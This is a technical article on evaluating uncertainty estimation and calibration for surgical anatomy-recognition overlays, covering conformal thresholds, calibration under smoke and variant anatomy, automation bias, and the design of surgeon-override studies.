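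Distance scores measure how far an image lies from the training data. The developer runs the training images through the network and stores the mean μ and covariance Σ of its internal features. For a new frame with features f, the Mahalanobis distance is:

D = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

This measures distance relative to how much the features normally vary.

Conformal prediction uses labelled calibration cases to turn any of these scores into a rule with a stated error rate. Suppose a model scores how clearly each operation shows the critical view of safety (CVS), and the developer has 99 operations in which experts judged the view absent. The developer sets the threshold at the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If a new operation without the view resembles those 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold.

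For labels, conformal prediction can return a set such as "cystic duct or common bile duct". For masks, *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (2025) describes widening the outline until it covers enough of the true object in enough calibration images. This gives a useful safety margin around a duct, but it doesn't correct a mask placed on the wrong duct.

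At 25 frames a second, the software has 40 milliseconds for each frame. The table assumes a network that takes 15 milliseconds per pass and runs its passes one after another.

| Method | Time per frame | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax or entropy | about 15 ms | None |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 150 ms | None |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 75 ms | Training and storing 5 networks |
| 5 networks with 3 dropout passes each | 225 ms | As above |
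| Distance score | slightly over 15 ms | Stored training features |
| Conformal threshold | as for the score it uses | Labelled calibration patients |

The combination of 5 networks and 3 passes comes from *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025). Speed matters less in that application than in surgery. For surgery, a developer could run the passes in parallel on several processors, or check only every tenth frame, in which case the software may detect a problem 0.4 seconds late.

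### Unclear images and unfamiliar images

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image itself, such as when a film of blood blurs the edge of a duct, while epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in training, such as when a hospital uses a camera not represented in the training data.

An ensemble can roughly separate uncertainty caused by an unclear image from uncertainty caused by unfamiliar input. If five networks all give a pixel a 50% chance of being duct, the entropy of their average prediction and the average of their individual entropies are both 0.693. Since the networks all give the same uncertain prediction, the image itself is probably unclear. If three networks give 99% and two give 1%, the entropy of the average is 0.67, but each network's own entropy is only 0.06. The difference, 0.62, measures the disagreement between their predictions and suggests unfamiliar input.

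Networks trained on the same footage can make the same mistake, so low disagreement doesn't prove that an image is familiar. Disagreement also depends on the method. In the breast ultrasound study, it averaged 0.002 with dropout and 0.013 with an ensemble, so a threshold chosen for one would be wrong for the other.

### Expected calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its outputs are right 80% of the time when it gives them 80% confidence. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts outputs into bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence:

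ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of outputs in bin m, and N is the total number of outputs. The table gives a worked example with 1,000 invented masks, each counted as correct if its IoU exceeds a fixed threshold.

| Mean confidence in bin | Masks | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
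| 0.95 | 700 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.070 |

The ECE is 0.085, and most of it comes from the masks the model was surest about.

The result depends on how the tester draws the bins, and small test sets make it unstable. The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared difference between confidence and outcome. In its simplest form, a wrong mask has a squared difference of 0.90 at 0.95 confidence and 0.30 at 0.55 confidence.

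Calculating ECE over all pixels can also hide a model's failure to detect small structures. A duct of 300 pixels fills 0.13% of a 640 × 360 frame. A model that marks the entire frame as background with complete confidence misses the duct but has an ECE of only 0.0013. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026) raises the same concern about small regions in brain tumour scans. The tester should therefore calculate ECE over whole masks, or over pixels near the duct.

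### Can the confidence value sort right from wrong?

A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has an ECE of 0, but its confidence can't help anyone find the wrong outputs. Failure-detection AUROC measures how well uncertainty identifies errors, as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Random uncertainty scores give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

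A risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate would change if the least confident outputs were withheld. The tester ranks outputs from most to least confident, keeps the top 10%, then 20% and so on, and plots the error rate among those kept. A smaller area under the curve is better. If the model makes any errors, even a perfect ranking leaves some area, because full coverage includes those errors. For an overall error rate r, the minimum area is r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

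*Scene graph-guided uncertainty decomposition improves confidence calibration in surgical visual question answering* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties in a system that answers written questions about surgical images, such as whether a grasper is touching the liver. The system estimates uncertainty about the objects, the relations between them and the whole scene, and withholds its answer if any of the three estimates exceeds its threshold. The test set had 43,855 questions.

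The system was right 63.58% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.97%. A simpler model had a slightly lower ECE, 16.76%, but a worse Brier score. Part of the system's ECE comes from underconfidence, since answers given about 85% confidence were right 96.6% of the time. Removing the calibration step lowered the ECE slightly, to 16.88%, although according to the text that step produced the largest improvement in ECE.

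The system's ranking of answers by confidence was much better than its calibration. The area under the risk–coverage curve was 0.0861, against a minimum of 0.076 for that error rate, and almost none of the most confident 30% of answers were wrong. When Song and colleagues corrupted 30% of the relations the system had extracted from the image, accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, but the area rose to 0.1121, against a minimum of 0.093. The gap from the minimum roughly doubled, so the system's confidence became noticeably worse at separating wrong answers from right ones.

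These results probably overstate the system's performance. All the questions come from 16 video clips. The team split the questions 70:15:15 and left tests on unseen clips for future work, so questions about the same clips probably appear in both the training and test data. The team also corrupted the extracted relations rather than the images, so the effect of smoke or blood is unknown. *When to Trust the Answer* (2025) applies another kind of stress by rewording the questions in an older surgical question set.

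### A clean-video threshold in smoke

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 clean frames to set a confidence threshold at which only 2% of the masks shown are wrong, then applies the same threshold to smoky frames. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Clean | Smoke, threshold filters as well as before | Smoke, threshold filters less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right masks | 950 | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong masks | 50 | 400 | 400 |
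| Right masks shown | 882 | 557 | 480 |
| Wrong masks shown | 18 | 144 | 240 |
| **Share of shown masks that are wrong** | **2%** | **21%** | **33%** |

In the middle column, the threshold still stops 64% of wrong masks, as it did on clean video. But the error rate among shown masks rises tenfold, because smoke produces eight times as many wrong masks. In the last column, the model is also overconfident, and the threshold stops only 40% of wrong masks.

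A test outside surgery shows a similar pattern. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), strong blur and noise cut the Dice score from 0.764 to 0.186, while the AUROC of the uncertainty fell only from 0.765 to 0.655. The uncertainty still partly tracked the errors, but most pixels were wrong, so withholding the most uncertain ones removed few of the errors.

### Why calibration fails under distribution shift

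Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides the network's scores by a constant T before applying softmax. If a pixel's score for duct exceeds its score for background by 4, softmax gives duct a probability of 98%. With T = 2, the probability is 88%. The 88% is correct if such pixels are duct 88% of the time on the clean calibration video. If smoke lowers that share to 60% and the gap in scores stays at 4, the model's output is still 88%. Correcting that would take a T of about 10, which would make the model far too underconfident on clean video.

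With two labels, temperature scaling also leaves the order of the outputs unchanged, so it can't improve the AUROC or the risk–coverage curve.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight non-surgical tasks with real shifts, such as new scanners or new populations. Ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images, especially when the developer calibrated the networks individually before combining them. For single models, adding a few unrelated images to the calibration set helped most. But better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images, so a tester should report calibration on both kinds of image.

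Conformal guarantees require exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change the probabilities. The guarantees weaken when the calibration frames are clean and the new frame is smoky, because such frames are not exchangeable. Frames from one operation also resemble each other too closely, so the developer should count patients rather than frames as calibration cases.

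Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate. A 10% overall error rate could mean 5% in ordinary patients and 50% in the worst tenth or so. *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every kind of case without assumptions about the data.

Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, showed this on 300 test videos from the SAGES challenge on the critical view of safety. *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* reports that the challenge reduced calibration error by over 80%, but that is a relative figure for individual conditions and doesn't establish when software should confirm the whole view. Xiang and colleagues built a check that analyzes the 90 seconds before the surgeon applies the first clip and confirms the view if its score stays above a threshold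 for three seconds. They set a conformal threshold for a false-confirmation rate of 10%.

| Videos in which most experts judged the view absent | Wrongly confirmed, standard threshold | Wrongly confirmed, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25 of 238 (10.5%) | 7 of 238 (2.9%) |
| One of three experts judged it present | 8 of 39 (20.5%) | 2 of 39 (5.1%) |
| No expert judged it present | 17 of 199 (8.5%) | 5 of 199 (2.5%) |

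The overall rate was close to the target of 10%, but the rate in disputed videos was twice that, with an interval from 9% to 37%. Five of the eight disputed videos failed the condition most directly linked to cutting the wrong duct, which is that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder.

Better recognition may not fix this. If 27% of the negative videos are disputed and the overall error rate stays at 10%, halving the error rate in clear-cut videos from 6% to 3% allows the rate in disputed videos to rise from 21% to 29%. Among the team's 11 development models, the more accurate ones tended to confirm more disputed videos, although the interval for that correlation just included zero.

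The stricter threshold had to keep the error rate below 10%, with 90% confidence, in each of several groups, including disputed videos and the larger groups by country and equipment vendor. It also limited confirmations that came before the view was visible, but it reduced the rate of timely confirmation for videos that did show the view from 35% to 10%. Under either threshold, nearly half of all confirmations were wrong (25 of 54 and 7 of 15), because videos without the view were almost four times as common as videos with it.

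Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee did not cover their system as tested. Videos from one hospital were not independent, the thresholds came from five models together, and 21% of test videos showed the view, compared with 29% of training videos.

### Measurements in smoke and other poor images

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 methods for detecting unfamiliar images. In one benchmark, they trained a network to name instruments in smoke-free gallbladder video and checked whether each method could separate smoky frames from clean ones.

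| Method | AUROC, smoky against clean frames |
|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.320 |
| Softmax after temperature scaling | 0.317 |
| Dropout | 0.320 |
| ViM, which combines internal features with output scores | 0.724 |

The network was usually more confident on smoky frames than on clean ones, and extra passes with dropout did not change this. The higher confidence may partly come from training on the same patients, because four of the five operations that supplied smoky test frames had also supplied training images, while the clean test frames came from one operation that was not in the training data. The network could also have been right on many of the smoky frames, because the instrument was still clearly distinguishable at the "medium" level. A tester should compare smoky and clean frames from the same operations, using only operations not used in training, and record whether each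 output is correct.

The results for unfamiliar instruments are more worrying. When the network labelled something a grasper, its mean confidence was 79% in familiar video and 94% in video of robotic surgery on pigs, which used instruments absent from its training. *DBMF* (Yue, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) combined an image score with a score for how well the image matches text, and improved detection on public endoscopic images by up to 24.84%.

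*Beyond Uncertainty* measures errors directly. Its monitor combines 22 measurements of the mask, the frame and the preceding masks, and takes about half a millisecond per frame. The monitor detected failed instrument masks with an AUROC of 0.814 on corruption types left out of its training, compared with 0.481 for entropy. Much of the gain probably came from training a classifier at all, since a version that used only confidence measurements did nearly as well.

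Among corrupted frames alone, the monitor's AUROC was 0.946, which suggests that it does more than detect corruption. Part of that figure came from detecting how severe the corruption was, since the AUROC was only 0.81 to 0.86 at each single severity. The test used only three surgical sequences and covered blur, noise, brightness, contrast and compression, but not smoke or blood. On clean video, the interval for the monitor's AUROC ran from 0.48 to 0.99 for the worst failures.

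With one threshold for all frames, the monitor missed 10% of failures overall but 50.5% at the mildest severity, where a surgeon would have the least reason to doubt the mask. Separate thresholds for each severity reduced that to 9.3%, but false alarms on mildly corrupted frames rose from 12.8% to 58.7%. A live system would also have to estimate the severity before choosing a threshold.

Entropy did better than the monitor with SAM2 (0.988 against 0.930) because SAM2's uncertainty was usually high when it failed. The best uncertainty method for one model may therefore not suit another.

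### Why variant anatomy is the hardest case

Smoke changes the whole image, so software can detect it even when the model's own confidence is useless. But a low right posterior duct in a clean, well-lit field barely changes a distance score. In Gutbrod and colleagues' tests on tissue slides, the best method separated images almost perfectly when the scanner, hospital and cell type all differed, but did much worse when only the cell type differed.

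Ensembles may not help either. In *VIDS-Seg* (2026), they stayed overconfident on heart scans of infants, an unfamiliar patient group, even after recalibration, though the paper proposes a rival method. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) points out that uncertainty in masks also concentrates at object edges. A mask that labels the common bile duct as the cystic duct could therefore have a slightly uncertain outline and a completely confident interior.

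Perfect calibration would not prevent confident errors on variant anatomy. In the earlier example, a model that had learned the true frequencies gave the usual layout a probability of 91%, so with a 90% threshold the model would still show that label for patients who have the variant.

The tester has to measure the model's confidence on a separate group of patients whose variants are known from X-ray or MRI. Using the same reasoning as the rule of three, but with 90% confidence, Xiang and colleagues calculate that this calibration requires at least 22 cases for a 10% error limit, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%, with no errors in any of them. The software can then be used in surgery without identifying who has the variant, because the developer needs the group only to set the confidence threshold. But if the model's confidence is the same for right and wrong labels, the only safe threshold may be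 one that hides nearly every label.

### The test protocol

The developer sets the threshold on footage from other patients and freezes it. The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. **Raise severity in steps.** Run the same clips at grades 0 to 3, one condition at a time and then in combination. Repeat with real smoke and blood.
2. **Plot error and uncertainty against severity.** Both should rise together. If error rises and uncertainty stays flat, the model is failing silently. If uncertainty rises and error doesn't, it is reacting to the smoke itself and will hide good masks.
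3. **Calculate AUROC within each grade.** Pooling the grades rewards a model for noticing that the image is bad.
4. **Report what the surgeon would have seen.** For each grade, give the share of frames with an output, the error rate among those outputs, and the share of wrong outputs withheld. A system that hides everything makes no visible errors, so the plan also needs a minimum coverage for grades 0 and 1.
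5. **Compare with simple rules.** Withhold the same number of frames at random, then withhold the smokiest ones. An uncertainty method that can't beat both isn't worth its computing time.
6. **Test variants separately.** Compare confidence in wrong duct labels with confidence in right ones, using clear frames only.

Intervals should come from resampling patients, as for the other scores.

A single threshold for withholding the overlay makes it flicker when uncertainty fluctuates around that threshold. Two thresholds prevent this. For example, the software might hide the duct when uncertainty exceeds 0.5 and restore it only after uncertainty has stayed below 0.3 for half a second. The three-second rule in Xiang and colleagues' check also filters out brief spikes, but a delay that long would exceed the overlay's half-second limit.

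Recovery needs a separate test because a video model uses information from earlier frames and may carry an error forward after the view clears. The tester adds smoke to a clean clip for 1, 5 or 20 seconds, then removes it and compares the output with that of an uninterrupted clean run. The tester measures how long the overlay stays visible after the duct disappears, how long it stays hidden after the duct reappears, and how long the model's masks take to match the clean run again. The tester should also count swapped labels in the first seconds after the overlay returns, when the surgeon may be about to resume cutting.

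Withholding output is riskier when the software controls an instrument. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025), the robot returns control to the surgeon when its ensemble's uncertainty indicates an unfamiliar situation. A surgeon can carry on without an overlay, but if a robot stops halfway through a stitch, the surgeon has to take over with the needle already in the tissue. A recovery test for such a robot has to measure how quickly and safely the surgeon can do this.

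## Testing uncertainty displays and surgeon override

Some wrong masks pass even a well-chosen confidence threshold. In the invented smoke example, 21% to 33% of the masks on screen were wrong, and only the surgeon could stop them from doing harm. A tester therefore has to measure how often surgeons reject wrong output, and whether displaying the model's uncertainty changes that rate.

The main danger is automation bias. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* uses the term for two kinds of mistake: following a recommendation despite contrary evidence, and failing to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a surgeon might clip the common bile duct because the overlay coloured it green, or overlook a leaking vessel because no alarm sounded. SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, warns in *Risk and liability in the deployment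 of AI systems for surgery* that surgeons may passively accept a wrong recommendation. It adds that such risks can come from how people interpret the output as well as from flawed code or data.

### What surgeons prefer to see

The best survey of uncertainty displays in surgery comes from pituitary operations, in which the surgeon works through the nose. The target is the sella, a bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland and has a carotid artery on either side. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons an outline of the anatomy with five aids and asked them to rate each aid on five questions.

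| Aid shown with the outline | What it displays | Mean rating out of 5 | Rating for showing how accurate the AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | Confidence at each point, as colours | 4.18 | 4.32 |
| Certainty score | Average confidence for each structure, in per cent | 4.08 | 4.38 |
| Scene similarity score | How closely the image resembles the training images | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | Two similar training images | 3.68 | 3.64 |
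| Saliency map | The parts of the image that mattered most to the model | 3.62 | 3.53 |

The surgeons also ranked the five aids against the plain outline. They ranked both certainty displays clearly above it, but not the saliency map or the nearest neighbours.

These results show which displays surgeons preferred, not whether the displays improved their decisions. Every surgeon saw the same still image, and the researchers drew the displays by hand with plausible but invented values. The certainty score was rated highest for showing how accurate the AI is, although no model had produced the number. Surgeons evidently can't tell just by looking whether a percentage reflects the AI's accuracy. A tester has to check that separately. In the smoky frames that Gutbrod and colleagues tested, a network's confidence was usually higher than in clean ones.

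Future tests could draw on the surgeons' comments. One asked whether 75% certainty was enough to drill beside the carotid artery. Another expected to accept 80% if the other structures scored in the 60s, but not if they scored in the 90s. Some found the map cluttered, while others disliked looking away from the operation to read a number. Overall, they thought numbers were more practical during surgery and maps were more useful for teaching afterwards.

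### When more trust is an improvement

Two studies of medical scans recorded how doctors responded to real uncertainty maps. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025), four experienced oncologists corrected a model's outlines of the prostate and rectum in 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same outlines again, this time with a colour map showing how much ten versions of the model disagreed.

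With the uncertainty map, participants edited half as many points in the parts of the prostate scans where the displayed uncertainty was lowest. Their edits to the rectum showed no clear pattern. Rogowski and colleagues had expected the map to draw attention to uncertain areas, but its main effect was to discourage editing in the more certain ones. Three of the four participants also worked 14% to 33% faster with the map. Participants always worked with the map second, so some of the change may reflect practice. The study also had no independent reference for the correct outline, so it can't show whether the skipped edits were needed.

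The oncologist whose ratings changed most with the map was the one who did not find it helpful, so asking users whether a display influences them is a poor substitute for measuring what they do.

In the second study, *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), nine physicians reviewed a model's outlines of infected tissue in 30 patients. With an uncertainty map, their average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust rose most among the resident physicians, the least experienced group.

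The researchers chose ten patients with good outlines, ten with middling ones and ten with poor ones. A useful uncertainty map should raise trust in the good outlines and lower it in the poor ones, but the published average combines all three groups. In four of five obvious failures, the map flagged the area where the outline was wrong. It is unknown whether the physicians then trusted those outlines less.

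More trust helps only when the model is right. Suppose 80 of 100 masks are right, and a new display makes surgeons 10 percentage points more likely to accept any mask. They will accept eight more right masks and two more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong mask does more than four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the display makes surgery more dangerous. The ratio could easily be higher than four for a duct overlay, because a right mask may save a minute while a wrong one may lead to a bile duct injury. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, describes a similar problem in which explanations of software suggestions can also increase trust in wrong suggestions.

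In *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, Hudson, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured trust separately for good and bad output. They randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see either a plain outline of the sella or one with reliability labels and background information about the model. On the clip where the model did best, median trust was 5 out of 7 in both groups. On the clip where it did worst, trust was 3.00 with the added information and 3.67 without it, which is the pattern a good display should produce.

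The two groups drew the sella about equally well on both clips. When the model was wrong, the group that saw the labels made more consistent drawings, but it had also received the background information, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

### How often surgeons accept wrong suggestions

In a study published in *Surgical Endoscopy* in November 2026, Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested how surgeons react to wrong overlays. Nineteen surgeons judged incisions suggested by mock-up overlays on 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. According to *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in the surgical newsletter STITCHES, the surgeons accepted 60.6% of wrong suggestions (43 of 71) and 76.9% of correct ones.

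The difference is 16.3 percentage points. It would be zero if surgeons could not tell right from wrong at all, and 100 if they could do so perfectly.

The gap has a weakness, which is that it also depends on how willing surgeons are to accept suggestions in general. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each suggestion gives the surgeon an impression of how right it looks, that correct suggestions look better on average, and that the surgeon accepts anything above a personal cut-off. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong suggestions, in standard deviations:

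d′ = z(share of correct accepted) − z(share of wrong accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. For Morais and colleagues' results:

d′ = z(0.769) − z(0.606) ≈ 0.74 − 0.27 = 0.47

A d′ of 0 means no ability to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. At a d′ of 0.47, a surgeon shown one of each side by side would pick the correct one about 63% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. A surgeon with the same d′ who accepted 99% of correct suggestions would also accept about 97% of wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates would shrink from 16 points to 2, although the surgeon's ability to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones had not changed.

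The published percentages are consistent with 160 correct and 71 wrong suggestions. If those counts are right, a surgeon who accepted every suggestion would have been right 69% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the real surgeons. Accepting every suggestion could still be unsafe, because accuracy gives a needless rejection the same weight as a dangerous incision.

The estimate of d′ is also imprecise. With these counts, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, and would be wider if it accounted for each surgeon having judged several frames. Pooling surgeons with different cut-offs can also make d′ look lower than it is for a typical surgeon. The result also depends on how obvious the errors were, because an error such as an incision through the middle of the liver is easy for anyone to reject.

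The 60.6% also doesn't measure automation bias on its own, because some surgeons would have chosen the same wrong place without help. Isolating the software's effect requires comparing aided decisions with unaided ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that had no unaided decisions either, but compared the same readers' answers under correct and wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, which made the product look reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

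Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so even they were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Correct suggestions may have raised accuracy, which would explain part of the gap in each group.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a much lower figure for automation bias, 7%, from an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images. But this counted only cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, though it appeared to make their effects worse. That matters for surgery because a surgeon may have only seconds to decide when a vessel bleeds.

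### Evidence that overlays help

Evaluators have to weigh the mistakes surgeons make when the output is wrong against the mistakes that correct output prevents. The largest experiment on this is the EUREKA study, named after a commercial program that colours anatomy in surgical video. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch five short videos of bowel operations with or without the coloured overlay. Three videos showed a real injury to the pancreas or a ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney. The surgeons had to pause the video when they thought an injury had happened and name the injured organ.

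| Video | Correct with overlay | Correct without overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Ureter injury, routine operation | 40.0% | 22.7% |
| Ureter injury, difficult operation | 50.7% | 28.0% |
| Pancreas injury | 77.3% | 70.7% |
| No injury, near the ureter | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| No injury, near the pancreas | 88.0% | 80.0% |

The overlay clearly helped surgeons recognise both ureter injuries and did not lead to significantly more false reports of injury. The difference for the pancreas could easily be due to chance. Most surgeons who recognised a ureter injury did so only after the 10 to 18 seconds in which it happened. Within that period, about 19% to 20% recognised it with the overlay, compared with 4% to 5% without. Faster recognition could still allow an earlier repair, but the study did not test whether the overlay would prevent the injury.

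Among surgeons with an advanced Japanese certificate in keyhole surgery, 19 of 27 (70.4%) recognized the pancreas injury with the overlay, compared with 22 of 26 (84.6%) without it. The difference is not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from about 36 points worse to 8 points better with the overlay. Ryu and colleagues suggest that overlays may sometimes distract experts or disrupt their usual way of searching the image, but they call this speculative. Surgeons without the certificate did better with the overlay (81.3%) than without it (63.3%), which makes the idea worth testing. The study made many comparisons without correcting for them, so either result could be due to chance.

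The EUREKA study had many surgeons but only three injuries, so the results may depend on those particular videos. No group saw deliberately wrong overlays.

In an earlier pituitary study, *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery* (2024), Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues asked 24 people, from medical students to experts, to outline the sella on six images. Participants then saw the software's outline and could change their own. The average Dice score rose from 70.7% to 77.5%. Students gained 12.8 points and experts 1.2.

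Students' outlines became worse on 22% of images and experts' on 17%, which the average doesn't show. These shares are approximate because the paper's counts of changed outlines don't quite agree. The researchers had chosen the clearest frames, with little blood or blurring, so the study can't show what happens when poor visibility affects both the surgeon and the model.

In the gallbladder pilot study by Sonoda's team, *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, ten trainees answered questions about ten-second clips. With an overlay of the gallbladder surface and the zone to avoid, correct answers rose from 58% to 90% on where to cut and from 70% to 92% on the gallbladder's edge. The paper's discussion gives different figures (64% to 90% and 62% to 88%) with no explanation.

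Each trainee watched the plain clips first and the overlay clips second, so practice may explain part of the gain. The questions also covered what the software was trained to show, so trainees could easily read the answers off the screen. None of the patients had moderate or severe gallbladder inflammation, where a second opinion would matter most.

*Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks* (Endo, Tokuyasu and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to measuring both benefit and harm. Eight surgeons marked the bile ducts on 20 clips, saw the software's landmarks, and could then change their marks. They changed 43 of 160. A panel of surgeons judged that 30 changes were safer, 1 was more dangerous and 12 were unimportant for the first cut. The software's masks overlapped poorly with the reference (a Dice score of 0.53 for the main duct and 0.21 for the cystic duct), so even rough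 landmarks can apparently prompt a surgeon to reconsider.

Endo's overlay also showed uncertainty by making the colour fainter as the software's confidence fell. This adds no clutter, but a wrong landmark predicted with high confidence will appear in the strongest colour.

### Designing the full evaluation

None of these studies combined known wrong output, degraded video and different uncertainty displays. A full evaluation of the duct overlay would cross all three. For example, 120 surgeons could watch 80 short clips each, with the surgeons randomly assigned to one of four groups:

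- no overlay
- coloured ducts only
- coloured ducts with a confidence percentage
- coloured ducts with a certainty map.

In each of the three overlay groups, every surgeon sees 72 correct overlays and eight wrong ones. Half of each kind appear on clear video and half on video where grade 2 smoke or blood hides part of the duct. The tester prepares both versions of every clip, but no surgeon sees the same clip twice. This design yields 240 decisions about wrong overlays for each display.

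The wrong overlays should include swapped ducts, misplaced outlines and invented ducts. They should come from at least 40 different clips, because adding more surgeons can't make up for testing only a few errors. Real model errors are best, shown with the model's original confidence scores. If the tester assigns low confidence to every wrong mask, the display will look much more useful than it is. The model should have been confident in at least half of the errors, and results for these should be reported separately, since a display that helps surgeons catch low-confidence errors may make them worse at catching confident ones.

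Wrong overlays make up 10% of this test, compared with about 30% in the experiments by Morais and Dratsch. A good model would be wrong even less often, and people tend to miss rare errors. A test with many errors may therefore make surgeons look more careful than they would be in practice. Opening the test with a run of correct overlays, as Dratsch and colleagues did, makes it more realistic.

For each video, the surgeon marks where to place the clip on the duct and rates their confidence from 0 to 100. They do this before and after the overlay appears, to show whether the software changed their decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends the same approach for thyroid scans, including a count of decisions that change from right to wrong.

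Suppose one group makes 240 decisions about wrong overlays, with the invented results below. Every wrong final answer matches the overlay.

| Answer before the overlay | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (192) | 144 | 48 |
| Wrong (48) | 8 | 40 |

The surgeons accepted 88 of 240 wrong overlays (37%), but 40 of those 88 answers were already wrong before the overlay appeared. In the other 48, surgeons switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the overlay. Those 48 are 25% of the 192 wrong-overlay decisions that surgeons had first got right, but only 2% of all 2,400 decisions in the group. All three percentages are correct, and a developer could choose to publish the most flattering one, so the plan should specify the main measure of harm as the share of initially right answers that became wrong after a wrong overlay, here 25%.

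Asking surgeons for an answer first may itself reduce automation bias, because they have to think before they see the suggestion. Nobody will ask them to do this during surgery, so the tester should show the overlay from the start on half of the clips and compare those answers with those of the group that had no overlay.

The report should include these measures for each display, separately for clear and degraded video:

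| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | Share of correct overlays the surgeon follows | Accepting everything gives 100% |
| Correct rejection | Share of wrong overlays the surgeon rejects | Rejecting everything gives 100% |
| d′ | Ability to tell correct from wrong overlays | Treats a harmless error and a swapped duct alike |
| Pull towards the overlay | How far the surgeon's mark moves towards the software's mark | Moving towards a correct mark is good |
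| Time | Seconds until the final decision | Faster decisions about wrong overlays may mean less checking |
| Gaze | Time spent looking at the tissue, the outline and the confidence display | Looking at something doesn't mean noticing that it is wrong |
| Workload | A standard questionnaire after each block of clips | Surgeons may not notice their own distraction |

Measuring the pull towards the overlay is useful for small errors that the surgeon partly accepts. If the surgeon's first mark is 10 mm from the software's mark and the final mark is 6 mm from it, the pull is 4/10, or 0.4. Aubreville used a similar weighted-averaging model and found that the software's advice had more influence under time pressure.

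Tracking surgeons' gaze could also help explain why an overlay works. Ryu and colleagues did not do this, so they can't tell whether the colours helped surgeons understand the anatomy or just drew their eyes to the right place. Adding a group that sees a plain arrow instead of a coloured ureter would help separate these two explanations.

Tests should measure surgeons' workload even when performance improves. *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery* reports a trial in which 19 neurosurgeons removed a simulated tumour with and without an overlay. With the overlay, their technical score rose from 17.3 to 19.8, but their workload score also rose, from 22.3 to 26.4. During a difficult operation, the extra workload could cancel out the benefit.

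### Testing silent misses

Surgeons can inspect a wrong outline, but nothing prompts them to check when the software misses a duct or a bleeding vessel. Khan, Mao and colleagues (2026) report in *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* that, in tests before the first operation, the model they later used in pituitary surgery found 88% of the sella's area but only 14% of the area of the carotid arteries. A surgeon could not safely assume that an area without colour contained no artery. The team started with the sella alone and added the carotid outlines after more training.

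To measure the effect, the tester shows clips that contain a hazard to three groups of surgeons. One group has no software, one has software that marks the hazard, and one has software that appears to be working but misses it. If surgeons without software notice 85% of bleeding vessels and those whose software misses the vessels notice 70%, false reassurance has lowered detection by 15 percentage points. A test that compares only working software with no software would not detect this drop.

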